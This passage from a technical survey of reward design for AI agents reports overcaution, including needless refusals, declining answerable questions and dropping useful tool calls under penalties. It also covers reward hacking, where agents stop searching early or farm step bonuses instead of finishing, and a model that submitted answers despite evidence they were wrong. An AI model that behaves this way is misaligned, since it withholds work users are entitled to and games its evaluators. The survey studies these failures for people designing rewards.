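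If a set of questions fails a stage, it earns nothing and the scoring stops. The order matters because a question that the report already answers is always answerable. Without the first stage, the model could read that a build failed with exit code 1, ask for the exit code, and score well in the third stage.

The table shows the results on 250 bug reports.

| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
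|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| The small model before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| The small model, trained without stage 3 | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The small model, trained with all four stages | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied on success. Its main advantage is that it needed about 40% fewer questions. Without the third stage, the questions were almost useless, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that unanswerable questions make the coding agent perform worse by cluttering its context.

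This reward is closer to precision than recall because every stage averages over the questions the model asked. One excellent question about an error message could score higher than three questions that together uncover everything. Nothing in the reward directly penalizes the model for missing a gap, though training did not reduce it to asking one question per report. Its precision also remained modest, since users could have answered only about 37% of its questions, about the same as for GPT-5.

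### Crediting a question for what follows

The benefit of a question often appears several turns later, so *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply and scores the whole conversation against the user's goal. If Composer's questions scored zero because no edit followed immediately, this kind of reward would help by crediting a useful question for the better edit it led to.

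*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures the value of the answer more directly. It rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises a model's estimated probability of the correct result, which resembles p′ − p in the earlier cost-of-a-question model. The estimate comes from a frozen copy of a model. If it came from the model in training, the reward would drift, and that model might learn to earn more reward by being less certain before it asked.

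### Asking too much or guessing

In HiL-Bench's published results, missed blockers were the bigger problem. The table covers both kinds of task. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
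| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |

When given all the missing details, the models in the main comparison solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1 to 1.5 questions per task, although the average task had almost four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and nearly two-thirds were irrelevant. Claude missed half the blockers and wasted 60% of its questions. It also didn't always ask when it noticed a gap. In 8 of 20 failures of one type on the database tasks, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it without asking.

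Current models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved, because the scores for several older models closely match their success rates in the paper. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so the test conditions may have changed. Models almost never solve these tasks without the missing details, so the leading models must now be uncovering most of the blockers. The scores don't measure how many needless questions they ask.

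*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models still leave a good deal unasked or misunderstood. Its 100 tasks are based on software projects from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. It can ask any number of questions without penalty and has instructions to ask about critical details.

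| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered working software on 67% of the tasks after questioning the client. Missed questions caused only some of the failures. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, the models described it wrongly about 3% to 6% of the time. A task has about five requirements, and one mistake is enough to fail the whole task.

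*CONTRA* (2026) also reports that models often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. ClarifyGPT, an older method, asks many unnecessary questions because it writes several programs for the same request and asks when they behave differently. The method in *CONTRA* asks a question only if different answers would lead to programs that behave differently.

On this evidence, models with no special incentive to ask fail more often by guessing than by asking needless questions. But the benchmarks detect guesses better than needless questions. Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so an agent never faces a task where it should ask nothing, and *SWE-Clar* doesn't penalize questions. Sun and colleagues did test their agent on complete bug reports, and it asked questions about few of them. A test like that would best reveal an agent that, like Composer, asks about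 clear but difficult edits.

### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that their simulated users are too helpful. They reply at once, stay polite, and don't lose any time when an agent interrupts them.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer names and order numbers that real people left out.

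Making a simulator more realistic proved difficult. Agents succeeded less often with four models built to imitate people than with actual people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor role-playing rather than realism. When they rewrote another simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They caution that the results may not apply to coding. The people in their study were also acting as customers.

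Real programmers can be terse. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, a user asked for a change to a README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Simulated users who answer more helpfully than real ones make questions look more valuable than they are. Suppose an answer raises the chance of a good edit from 50% to 90% in simulation, but real users give a usable answer only half the time. The average gain is then 20 percentage points instead of 40. The penalty for asking may also be wrong. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Sun and colleagues set their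 penalties by trial and error to balance how often the agent asked, rather than basing them on the time real users lost.

Thirty-three people with programming experience tested the trained agent. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. They complained more often that GPT-5 and the untrained model asked too few. They rated the trained agent 3.75, almost the same as GPT-5 at 3.79, even though it solved 71% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 85%. The untrained model solved 70% but scored 3.45, which is good evidence that people valued the questions themselves.

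But the agent also asked these people more high-effort questions than the baselines did, although such questions had been rare in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch between the effort they estimated in simulation and the effort real people experienced. Some participants complained that the agent asked generic or excessive questions, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. Participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so an ordinary user would probably have struggled more.

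Simulations can also undervalue a question. In a study of programmers, *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) found that some of the agent's questions were irrelevant or too detailed, but others raised helpful ideas that the programmers had not considered. A reward that checks questions against the original task description would count many of these helpful questions as wasted, because the description doesn't answer them.

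## Using fewer tools and giving fewer answers to avoid penalties

An agent can also lower its risk of a penalty without asking the user anything. If every action can reduce its reward, training may favor taking fewer actions. The agent may then skip a search that would have helped, or answer "I don't know" to a question it could have got right. In a summary of costs and error rates, this can look like efficiency or care.

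### When every tool call gets a grade

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects to rewarding only the final answer, because this discourages good tool calls in rollouts that end in a wrong answer. In one example, a model is asked to name a man's paternal grandfather. It sensibly looks up the father first, but then gives the father's name as its answer, and the low reward penalizes both the search and the wrong answer.

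They therefore trained a second model, with 3 billion parameters, to grade each call. Its training labels came from DeepSeek-R1, which gave a call 1 if it was necessary and well made, and 0 otherwise. The grades run from 0 to 1, so no call earns a negative reward. The penalty appears only when the training algorithm subtracts a baseline.

The algorithm, GRPO, compares several rollouts on the same question. In its usual form, it pools the grades of all their tool calls and subtracts the average from each. Later calls tend to get lower grades because an early mistake makes the later ones worse. If first, second and third calls are equally common and average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the pooled average is 0.6, and a typical third call falls 0.2 below it. Answering after two calls avoids that penalty, even if the third call would have found the missing fact. Ma and colleagues call the resulting drop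 in tool use reward hacking.

The remedy is to compare third calls only with other third calls. A typical third call then has an advantage of zero, and a better one has a positive advantage. On seven question-answering benchmarks, this raised the average number of calls from 2.36 to 2.72. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%.

The number of tool calls rose on every benchmark, which is decent evidence that pooling the grades suppressed them. The evidence that the missing calls lowered accuracy is weaker, because the accuracy gap is small and the paper labels the call counts with a different algorithm, PPO, so the two results may come from different runs. The increase was also largest on simple factual questions, where an extra search probably helps least.

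Rewarding tool calls too freely causes the opposite problem, overuse. When Ma and colleagues graded only whether a call was well made, not whether it was necessary, the model made almost four calls per question on every benchmark. Its accuracy was 31.1%. When they graded both, the model made 2.75 calls per question and its accuracy was 34.9%.

### A price on every call

Two student reports from a Stanford course describe setups that penalize the agent directly for tool calls. Both use very small models, so they are more useful for illustrating the incentives than for predicting what a large agent would do.

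In *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, which is not a language model, in an artificial environment. The network can answer at once or first call a calculator or a lookup tool. Without tools, it has a 90% chance of being right on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With the right tools, it is almost always right, and a third of the tasks need both. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and each call carries a penalty.

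| Price per call | Calls per task (easy / medium / hard) | Accuracy (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 / 1.30 / 1.29 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0 / 1.29 / 1.29 | 93% / 100% / 100% |
| 0.30 | 0 / 0.71 / 1.16 | 93% / 90% / 94% |
| 0.50 | 0 / 0 / 0.68 | 93% / 53% / 67% |
| 1.00 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 93% / 53% / 9% |

With a penalty of 0.50 per call, it is still worth making the call on a hard task that needs only one, because the call adds 0.9 to the chance of success. If a task needs two calls, the combined penalty of 1.0 outweighs the gain. Two-thirds of the hard tasks need one call, and the network averaged 0.68 calls per hard task, as expected.

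At a price of 0.10, the network gives up about six points of accuracy on easy tasks and saves more than one call on each, which many developers would accept. At a price of 1.00, it fails 91% of the hard tasks, all of which it could have solved. Simply counting skipped calls would blur this difference. By Srinivasan's measure of underuse, the network skipped a tool it needed on 37% of tasks at a price of 0.10, yet that price gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. (The balance itself valued each call at 0.1, so this optimum was largely built in.)

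De Donno, in *Budget-Conditioned Tool Use for Countdown Reasoning*, used a real language model, though a tiny one with half a billion parameters. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the model could test its attempts with a Python interpreter. Each prompt stated a budget K of zero to three calls. If n is the number of calls made, the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.8\,\max(0,\, n - K)$$

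where a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one in the proper format 0.1. Calls within the budget were free. Even so, the model stopped using the interpreter altogether, whatever the budget.

De Donno blames the one-sided penalty, under which calls can only lose reward. Some rough arithmetic shows why that was enough. In a separate test, a model from the same project solved 18% of puzzles with no calls, 30.5% when limited to one and about 36% when limited to two. Suppose the model hasn't yet learned to read the budget and always makes the same number of calls:

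| Calls on every puzzle | Average reward for the answer | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

Making no calls scores highest of these habits. A model that used exactly its budget would average about 0.37, but it would have to learn what the number in the prompt meant before training taught it to stop making calls.

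De Donno then tried adding a reward bonus for useful calls within the budget. The model settled on one call per puzzle and still ignored the budget. Training it to imitate examples with the right number of calls worked better, as did having the software cut it off at the limit.

The model may have lost little by giving up the interpreter on this puzzle. A model trained without tools solved about 48% of the puzzles, while two versions trained to use the interpreter freely solved 41% and 48%. With only 50 test puzzles, these results are hard to tell apart. The experiment still shows that a penalty can eliminate tool use that the designer meant to allow.

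### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Penalties can also lead an agent to give fewer answers, although most scoring encourages guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that admits it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken patch. Under such scoring, guessing can only help, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and the guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

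OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first because it got two more questions right per hundred, even though it also got 49 more wrong.

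The usual fix is to score a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −L. By the threshold rule from Cursor's autocomplete model, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score, with L = 1, as a training reward, and compared each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If a group has one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average reward is −0.5, so declining has an advantage of +0.5. If it has one right answer and one "I don't know", the average is +0.5, so declining has an advantage of −0.5. A reward of −1 for everything except a right answer would treat both responses in the first group the same, and in the paper's experiments it almost eliminated "I don't know".

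The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model can consult retrieved documents. In the last three rows, the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| "I don't know" earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
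| "I don't know" earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| "I don't know" earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When declining earned a reward of zero, the model made less than half as many errors as before training and also answered more questions correctly, which is good evidence that it did not only learn to be more cautious.

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 increased "I don't know" answers by 8.6 points, while wrong answers fell by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to +0.5 increased "I don't know" answers by another 9.7 points, but right answers fell by 6.1 and wrong ones by 3.6, so right answers made up about 63% of the net loss. This is roughly what the designer asked for, since the change raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, and answers between those levels are mostly right. Whether this is too cautious depends on how much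 harm a wrong answer does.

Wei and colleagues also tried labeling in advance the questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if all were wrong, they gave +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for anything else. Under this rule, a model that later worked out the right answer would get −1 for giving it. Accuracy fell slightly, from 56.6% to 54.6%, and errors rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They suspect that the fixed labels became outdated as the model learned.

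### Cutting errors by answering less

It is hard to tell from an error rate alone whether a model declines the right questions. If the untrained Llama model had declined 55% of its answers at random, its error rate would have fallen from 43.5% to 19.6%, about the same as after the three-valued training, but it would have answered only 22% of the questions correctly instead of 56.6%.

Subtracting the error rate from the accuracy, as Wei and colleagues do in their main score, catches this case but still favors declining hard questions. A model that never answers scores zero, while the untrained Llama model averaged −20.9 over four benchmarks without retrieved documents. It would have scored higher by refusing every question, even though it got 32% of them right. The trained version of another model, Qwen2.5 7B, declined about 68% of the questions in the same setting and averaged 5.7, only a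 little better than never answering.

Even a sensible check for uncertainty discards some right answers. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Errors and accuracy both fell for every model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right each time, independently. It would give two right answers only 36% of the time, so the check would remove 24 of every 60 right answers. On questions the model knows well, with a 95% chance of being right, the check would remove only about 5 of every 95.

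### A very large penalty for forbidden actions

Some mistakes are so serious that a designer wants to prevent them almost regardless of what else the agent achieves. ToolRLA, the assistant for financial advisers described earlier, must not promise returns or recommend individual stocks. Liu gives up to one point each for format, correct tool use and efficiency, and subtracts 10 for a violation. A perfect answer that breaks a rule therefore scores −7, below the 0 for the worst answer that breaks none.

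The same arithmetic makes a cautious answer attractive whenever the checker might object. Suppose a full answer would earn 3 points, and a well-formatted answer that skips the necessary tools would earn 2. (The efficiency score penalizes extra steps but not missing ones, so the second answer could still earn that point.) If q is the chance that the checker flags the full answer, giving it pays only when

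$$3 - 10q > 2, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < 10\%$$

If the agent expects to earn only half the point for correct tool use, it should hold back at any risk above 5%. The checker combines fixed patterns with a small classifier, so some of that risk will come from harmless sentences that resemble forbidden ones.

The published results don't suggest that this happened on a large scale. The agent completed 88% of tasks with the penalty and 87% without it, so the penalty doesn't appear to have stopped it from finishing its work. After the first thousand training steps, fewer than 3% of rollouts were penalized for violations. But an agent can reduce violations by phrasing its answers properly or by leaving things out, and an overall completion rate on 500 private test queries could hide excess caution on the sensitive ones.

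Liu reports excessive refusals only for a later training stage, in which the model learned from compliance officers' preferences between pairs of answers. The first version needlessly refused 8% of queries. Adding about 300 examples that favored a helpful answer over an overcautious one, and changing a training setting, cut this to 1.5%. Liu gives no figure for the model just before that stage, so we can't tell whether the penalty of 10 contributed to the 8%. Violations fell from 12% with the previous software to 0.8% with the complete system, which includes the later stage.

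### Restraint or avoidance

People do want some of this restraint. A developer doesn't want to pay for a search that adds nothing, and a financial firm may prefer a few unhelpful answers to an illegal one. As with Composer's editing rate, the total numbers of tool calls and answers don't show on their own whether training has gone wrong. It is more useful to measure how the agent does on tasks it could have completed.

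Mathematics provides a stark example. Wei and colleagues tested an older method, R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" by imitation instead of reward. They trained Llama on factual questions and then gave it grade-school math problems from a benchmark called GSM8K:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
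| Three-valued reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning had by far the lowest error rate, but it solved almost none of the problems that the original model could solve, and it was right on only about 27% of the problems it still attempted. The three-valued reward reduced errors without reducing the number of right answers.

On MuSiQue, a set of harder questions that take several steps to answer, the same kind of training cut Qwen's errors from 76.7% to 5.3% when it had no documents to consult. Its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%. The lost right answers may have been ones Qwen could reliably give, or lucky guesses it stopped making.

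To tell these apart, a developer could run the original model 16 times on each task and keep only the tasks it solves at least 14 times, which would exclude most tasks it solved by lucky guessing. If the new model declines many of the remaining tasks, or skips tools that the original relied on to solve them, the penalty is probably too strong.

The random test suggested earlier for clarifying questions would also work here, by making the model attempt some of the tasks it declined. If the penalty for an error is 1, the model was right to decline if it solves fewer than half of these tasks, and too cautious if it solves most of them. Telling the model how its answers will be scored can also reveal excess caution. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the questions stated the scoring rule, so GPT-5-mini had apparently been withholding some correct answers.

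Forced attempts are less informative when an agent has avoided a tool for many training cycles, because it may no longer use the tool well. Its failures would then make its caution look justified. Running the same tasks on a checkpoint from before the penalty would show whether the agent could once solve them.

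## Stopping early: Chroma's search agent

A search agent has to decide when to stop searching. If it stops too soon, it may miss the one document that contains the answer, and the user sees only a quick, plausible list of results. Chroma (2026), a company that makes search databases, warns that training can teach an agent to stop too soon, and it designed the reward for its own agent, Context-1, to prevent this.

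Context-1 is a 20-billion-parameter model that finds documents for a larger model. It returns a ranked list of them and doesn't answer questions itself. Many questions take several searches, because one result supplies the search terms for the next. In one task, for example, the agent has to find the inauguration date of a sacred building in a western European capital, completed the year a certain Belgian ocean liner was launched. It has to work out that the building is a synagogue in Brussels before it can look for the date.

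The agent can search, look for exact patterns of text, read a document, and prune passages from its context to make room for new ones. Once its context passes a fixed limit, the harness rejects every call except pruning, so the agent has to prune or finish.

### What Context-1 earns reward for

The main part of the reward depends on the documents the agent returns. The score combines recall R, here the share of relevant documents that the agent returns, with precision P, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and gives recall a weight w:

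$$F = \frac{(1+w)\,P\,R}{w\,P + R}$$

Chroma starts training with w = 16 and lowers it to 4. The table shows the effect on a question with four relevant documents.

| The agent returns | Recall | Precision | Score, w = 16 | Score, w = 4 | Score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 documents, including all 4 relevant ones | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 2 documents, both relevant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

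With equal weights, the agent that returns only two documents would score higher. Chroma prefers the longer list because the larger model can ignore an irrelevant document but can't recover a missing one.

The reward has four other components:

| Component | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Trajectory recall | Credit for the share of relevant documents the agent came across, even if it later discarded them |
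| Answer bonus | +1.0 for retrieving a passage that contains the answer itself |
| Repeated pruning | −0.1 for each pruning call beyond the third in a row, up to −0.5 |
| Very long runs | 0 up to 64 turns, then a penalty that rises steadily to −0.5 at 128 turns |

The turn penalty rarely applies. Context-1 takes 5.2 turns on average, and a run would have to be about 12 times that long before the penalty reduced its reward. The penalty therefore can't explain why an agent would stop after one or two searches.

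### Why extra searching can go unrewarded

Chroma says that without credit for trajectory recall, the agent can settle on one or two broad searches and return whatever they find. The base model's results suggest why. It came across 64% of the relevant documents but returned only 36%, so if it earned credit only for what it returned, over 40% of the relevant documents it found would earn nothing. Searching further also fills the context, so an agent that is still bad at pruning has to prune more.

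Suppose a question has four relevant documents. In one run, the agent does a single broad search, finds two of them, and returns them with two irrelevant ones. In another, it keeps searching and finds all four, but discards two and returns the other two with three irrelevant documents. With w = 16, the short run scores 0.500 and the long one 0.493, so training slightly favors the short run.

Credit for trajectory recall reverses this. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a successor whose authors include members of the Context-1 team, gives the returned documents a weight of 0.7 and trajectory recall 0.3. With those weights, the short run earns 0.50 and the long one 0.64. The agent still has to learn to prune better, but meanwhile training doesn't discourage it from searching.

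Some early stopping is intentional. Chroma counts a run as successful once the agent finds the answer, so it did not train Context-1 to verify every remaining clue.

### Context-1 and its base model

Context-1 improved on its base model, gpt-oss-20b, on every main measure:

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | Context-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents it came across | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Relevant documents it returned | 36.1% | 64.1% |
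| Balanced score for recall and precision (w = 1) | 0.307 | 0.487 |
| Runs that found the answer | 54.1% | 79.8% |

Context-1 also took fewer turns than the base model, 5.2 instead of 6.7 on tasks that the base model could complete. But it made more tool calls per turn, 2.56 instead of 1.52, or about 13 per run instead of 10, so the drop in turns doesn't mean it searched less.

Better selection accounts for roughly 70% of the gain in recall, and more thorough searching for the rest. Context-1 returned about 87% of the relevant documents it came across, compared with 56% for the base model. If only selection had improved, the agent would still have come across 64% of all relevant documents, and its recall would have been about 56%.

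Chroma did not publish a comparison with a version trained without trajectory recall, which would be needed to show that trajectory recall prevents early stopping. It also published no figures on how often agents adopt a strategy of searching only once or twice. Comparing Context-1 with its base model can't replace the missing test, because Context-1 first learned to imitate searches by larger models such as Kimi K2.5. Chroma kept mostly the searches with high recall for that stage, so the agent may have learned to explore before reinforcement learning began.

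Jiang and colleagues tested both models on eight benchmarks. On average, the base model came across 59% of the relevant documents and Context-1 came across 76%. The gain averaged 28 percentage points on four benchmarks covering difficult web questions, patents and company filings, but only 5 points on the other four. This is good evidence that Context-1 searches more thoroughly, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

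Jiang and colleagues did run an ablation of their own agent's reward, but they removed a bonus for using a variety of tools. Without it, the agent ran many parallel searches and found more relevant documents, but neglected to select and check them. The recall of its final list levelled off at about 53%, compared with 60% with the bonus. Since their reward gives credit for trajectory recall, the result suggests that this credit can also encourage searching at the expense of selection. Their reward also subtracts points when the agent finds the answer but leaves it out of its list.

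### Other agents that stopped searching

Experiments on other agents support the claim more directly. *R²-Searcher* (2026) penalizes "lazy search", because an agent may otherwise collect an immediate reward after a single retrieval. Removing the penalty lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 4.9 points. The drop fits this explanation but doesn't by itself show that the agent searched less.

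*ABSeeker* (2026) compared a reward for the whole run with a method that gives each step its own credit. On 200 difficult web questions, the agent that received credit for each step searched longer and scored higher.

In the most extreme case, *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model to play three roles: a leader that divides up the question, searchers that look things up and write reports, and an answerer. In one version, the searchers earned reward only if the team's final answer was correct. After training, that version made no searches in 20,000 test runs, but its searchers still wrote reports in over 99% of them.

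| How the searchers learned | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training of any role | 28.6% |
| Reward for the team's final answer | 17.8% |
| No direct training, while the other roles learned | 29.8% |
| Token-by-token guidance from a trained teacher model | 38.7% |

Training the searchers on the final-answer reward therefore worked worse than not training them directly. The reward gives every searcher in a run the same credit, even if the leader never passes on a searcher's report, so a useful search can go unrewarded. The leader also received a small bonus of up to 0.1 for search activity, but this was not enough to keep the searches going. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so another run might not collapse as completely. The results still show that an agent can stop searching even when nothing in its reward penalizes a search.

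### Frontier models with a tight token budget

A model can also stop early because of the software around it. Chroma tested two setups on three frontier models that it had not trained. One setup had a budget of 24,000 tokens and the pruning tool, and the other had 200,000 tokens and no pruning. Each cell lists the score with the 24,000-token budget first.

| Model | Average of nine benchmarks | Company filings | Seal-0 (hard web questions) |
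|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.62 → 0.72 |

The averages come from 27 comparisons. The larger budget gave a better score in 19 of them and the same score in seven, and in the last, Sonnet scored slightly worse on BrowseComp-Plus. Chroma also tested how much the retrieved documents helped another model answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On that test, Sonnet did better with the larger budget and the other two did slightly worse.

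Chroma's explanation is that a model is more likely to finish early if the software keeps prompting it to prune or finish. With the larger budget, the models made more tool calls and retrieved more documents. However, Chroma says that its gentler reminder, which comes before the hard limit, appeared only during training, so the pressure in these tests presumably came from the running token count and the error messages after the hard limit.

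The comparison also changed two things at once. A model with 200,000 tokens gets fewer messages prompting it to finish, but it has room for more documents and can't discard a good one by mistake. A third setup, with the small budget but without those messages, would help separate these effects.

### When ending is free, quitting can pay

A simpler explanation for early stopping is a bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found in imitation learning. When ending an episode carries no penalty, agents stop early if each step is penalized and prolong the episode if each step is rewarded. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls these tendencies termination bias and survival bias.

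*DERAIL* tests for both with a small environment where the agent can move back and forth until time runs out, or leave. Each step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so with ten steps available, staying to the end earns +10 or −10. An algorithm that always leaves early would score very well in the second version and very badly in the first.

Survival bias can even look like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, with each attempt ending if it falls. They gave the robot the same positive reward at every step, with no information about how to hop. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright let it collect more reward.

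The same principle applies to searching. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of finding the answer, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. An agent that searches until it succeeds needs ten searches on average, so with a penalty of c per search, its average reward is 1 − 10c.

| Penalty per search | Search until the answer turns up | Give up at once, scored as 0 | Give up at once, scored as −1 |
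|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

With a penalty of 0.15 per search and none for giving up, the agent does best by quitting immediately, even though it would eventually have found every answer. Scoring −1 for giving up makes searching worthwhile again, but not if the penalty per search is 0.25. But if the answer isn't in the collection, penalizing the agent for giving up gives it a reason to keep searching until it hits a limit.

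Jiang and colleagues apply a mild form of this remedy. An agent that returns no documents scores −0.2, which is lower than any other properly formatted run can score. But their software automatically adds the eight best results of the first successful search to the agent's list of documents, so an agent that quits after one search normally avoids the penalty.

Penalizing only bad searches is also risky. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes an agent that was first trained only to retrieve documents containing the answer. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for runs with duplicate or invalid queries made the agent's behavior more stable but lowered its final performance, apparently because the penalty restricted its search for relevant documents.

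The reward also has to depend on how the run ended. In one test by Jena and colleagues, a room has four doors and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In tests of this kind, agents that received negative rewards at every step learned poor strategies, since opening any door stops those rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a value for the state after the end, but this also did poorly in these tests because it doesn't distinguish one ending from another. A search agent likewise needs different rewards for finding the answer and for giving up.

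Some search agents have stopped giving answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this happened when agents received partial credit for words that matched the correct answer. Adding a penalty on the agents' actions solved the problem. Jayadas and colleagues used a similar reward on a much smaller model and did not see the problem, and they say it remains unclear what triggers it.

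### When every step can earn a bonus

Rewarding intermediate work can cause the opposite error. In a student project at Stanford, a controller with about 7,000 parameters directed a language model as it repaired short Python programs. At each of up to 20 steps, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, running the tests, writing a new test or finishing.

The students trained the controller with three rewards, five times each, and tested it on 29 held-out problems:

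| Reward | Steps per attempt | Share of steps that chose to finish | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for finishing with the visible tests passing | 6.4 | 15% | 74% |
| The same, minus a small charge for tokens and test runs | 5.2 | 19% | 78% |
| The same as the first, plus bonuses for checking the work | 14.5 | 4% | 0% |

Under the small penalty, attempts became shorter and the success rate rose slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. The penalty therefore did not cause harmful early stopping. With the bonuses, the controller spent 31% of its steps running tests, compared with 8% under the penalty, and almost never chose to finish.

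A new valid test earned 0.05, and another 0.10 if it caught the bug. Seven tests that caught the bug would therefore earn 1.05, slightly more than finishing successfully, before small deductions for redundant tests. Fixing the bug would also end this source of reward. The controller would have earned the most reward by collecting bonuses for most of the 20 steps, then fixing the bug and finishing, but it did not learn to do this.

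Early in training, four of the five controllers solved 80% to 90% of a small sample of problems, but all five later fell to zero. The four had therefore begun to learn the task before the bonuses led them to stop solving it. The students had already limited the bonus for running tests to once after each edit, which closed one loophole but did not prevent the collapse.

The controller may have repaired code better than its score of zero suggests. It apparently always took its most likely action in the final evaluation, so if it rarely chose to finish in training, it might never have done so in the evaluation. If a repair counted only after the controller chose to finish, it could have fixed some programs and still scored zero.

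One remedy is to pay for good intermediate work only when the final result is correct. *Search-R2* (2026) does this by multiplying the two parts of the reward:

$$R = r_{\text{outcome}}\,(1 + r_{\text{process}})$$

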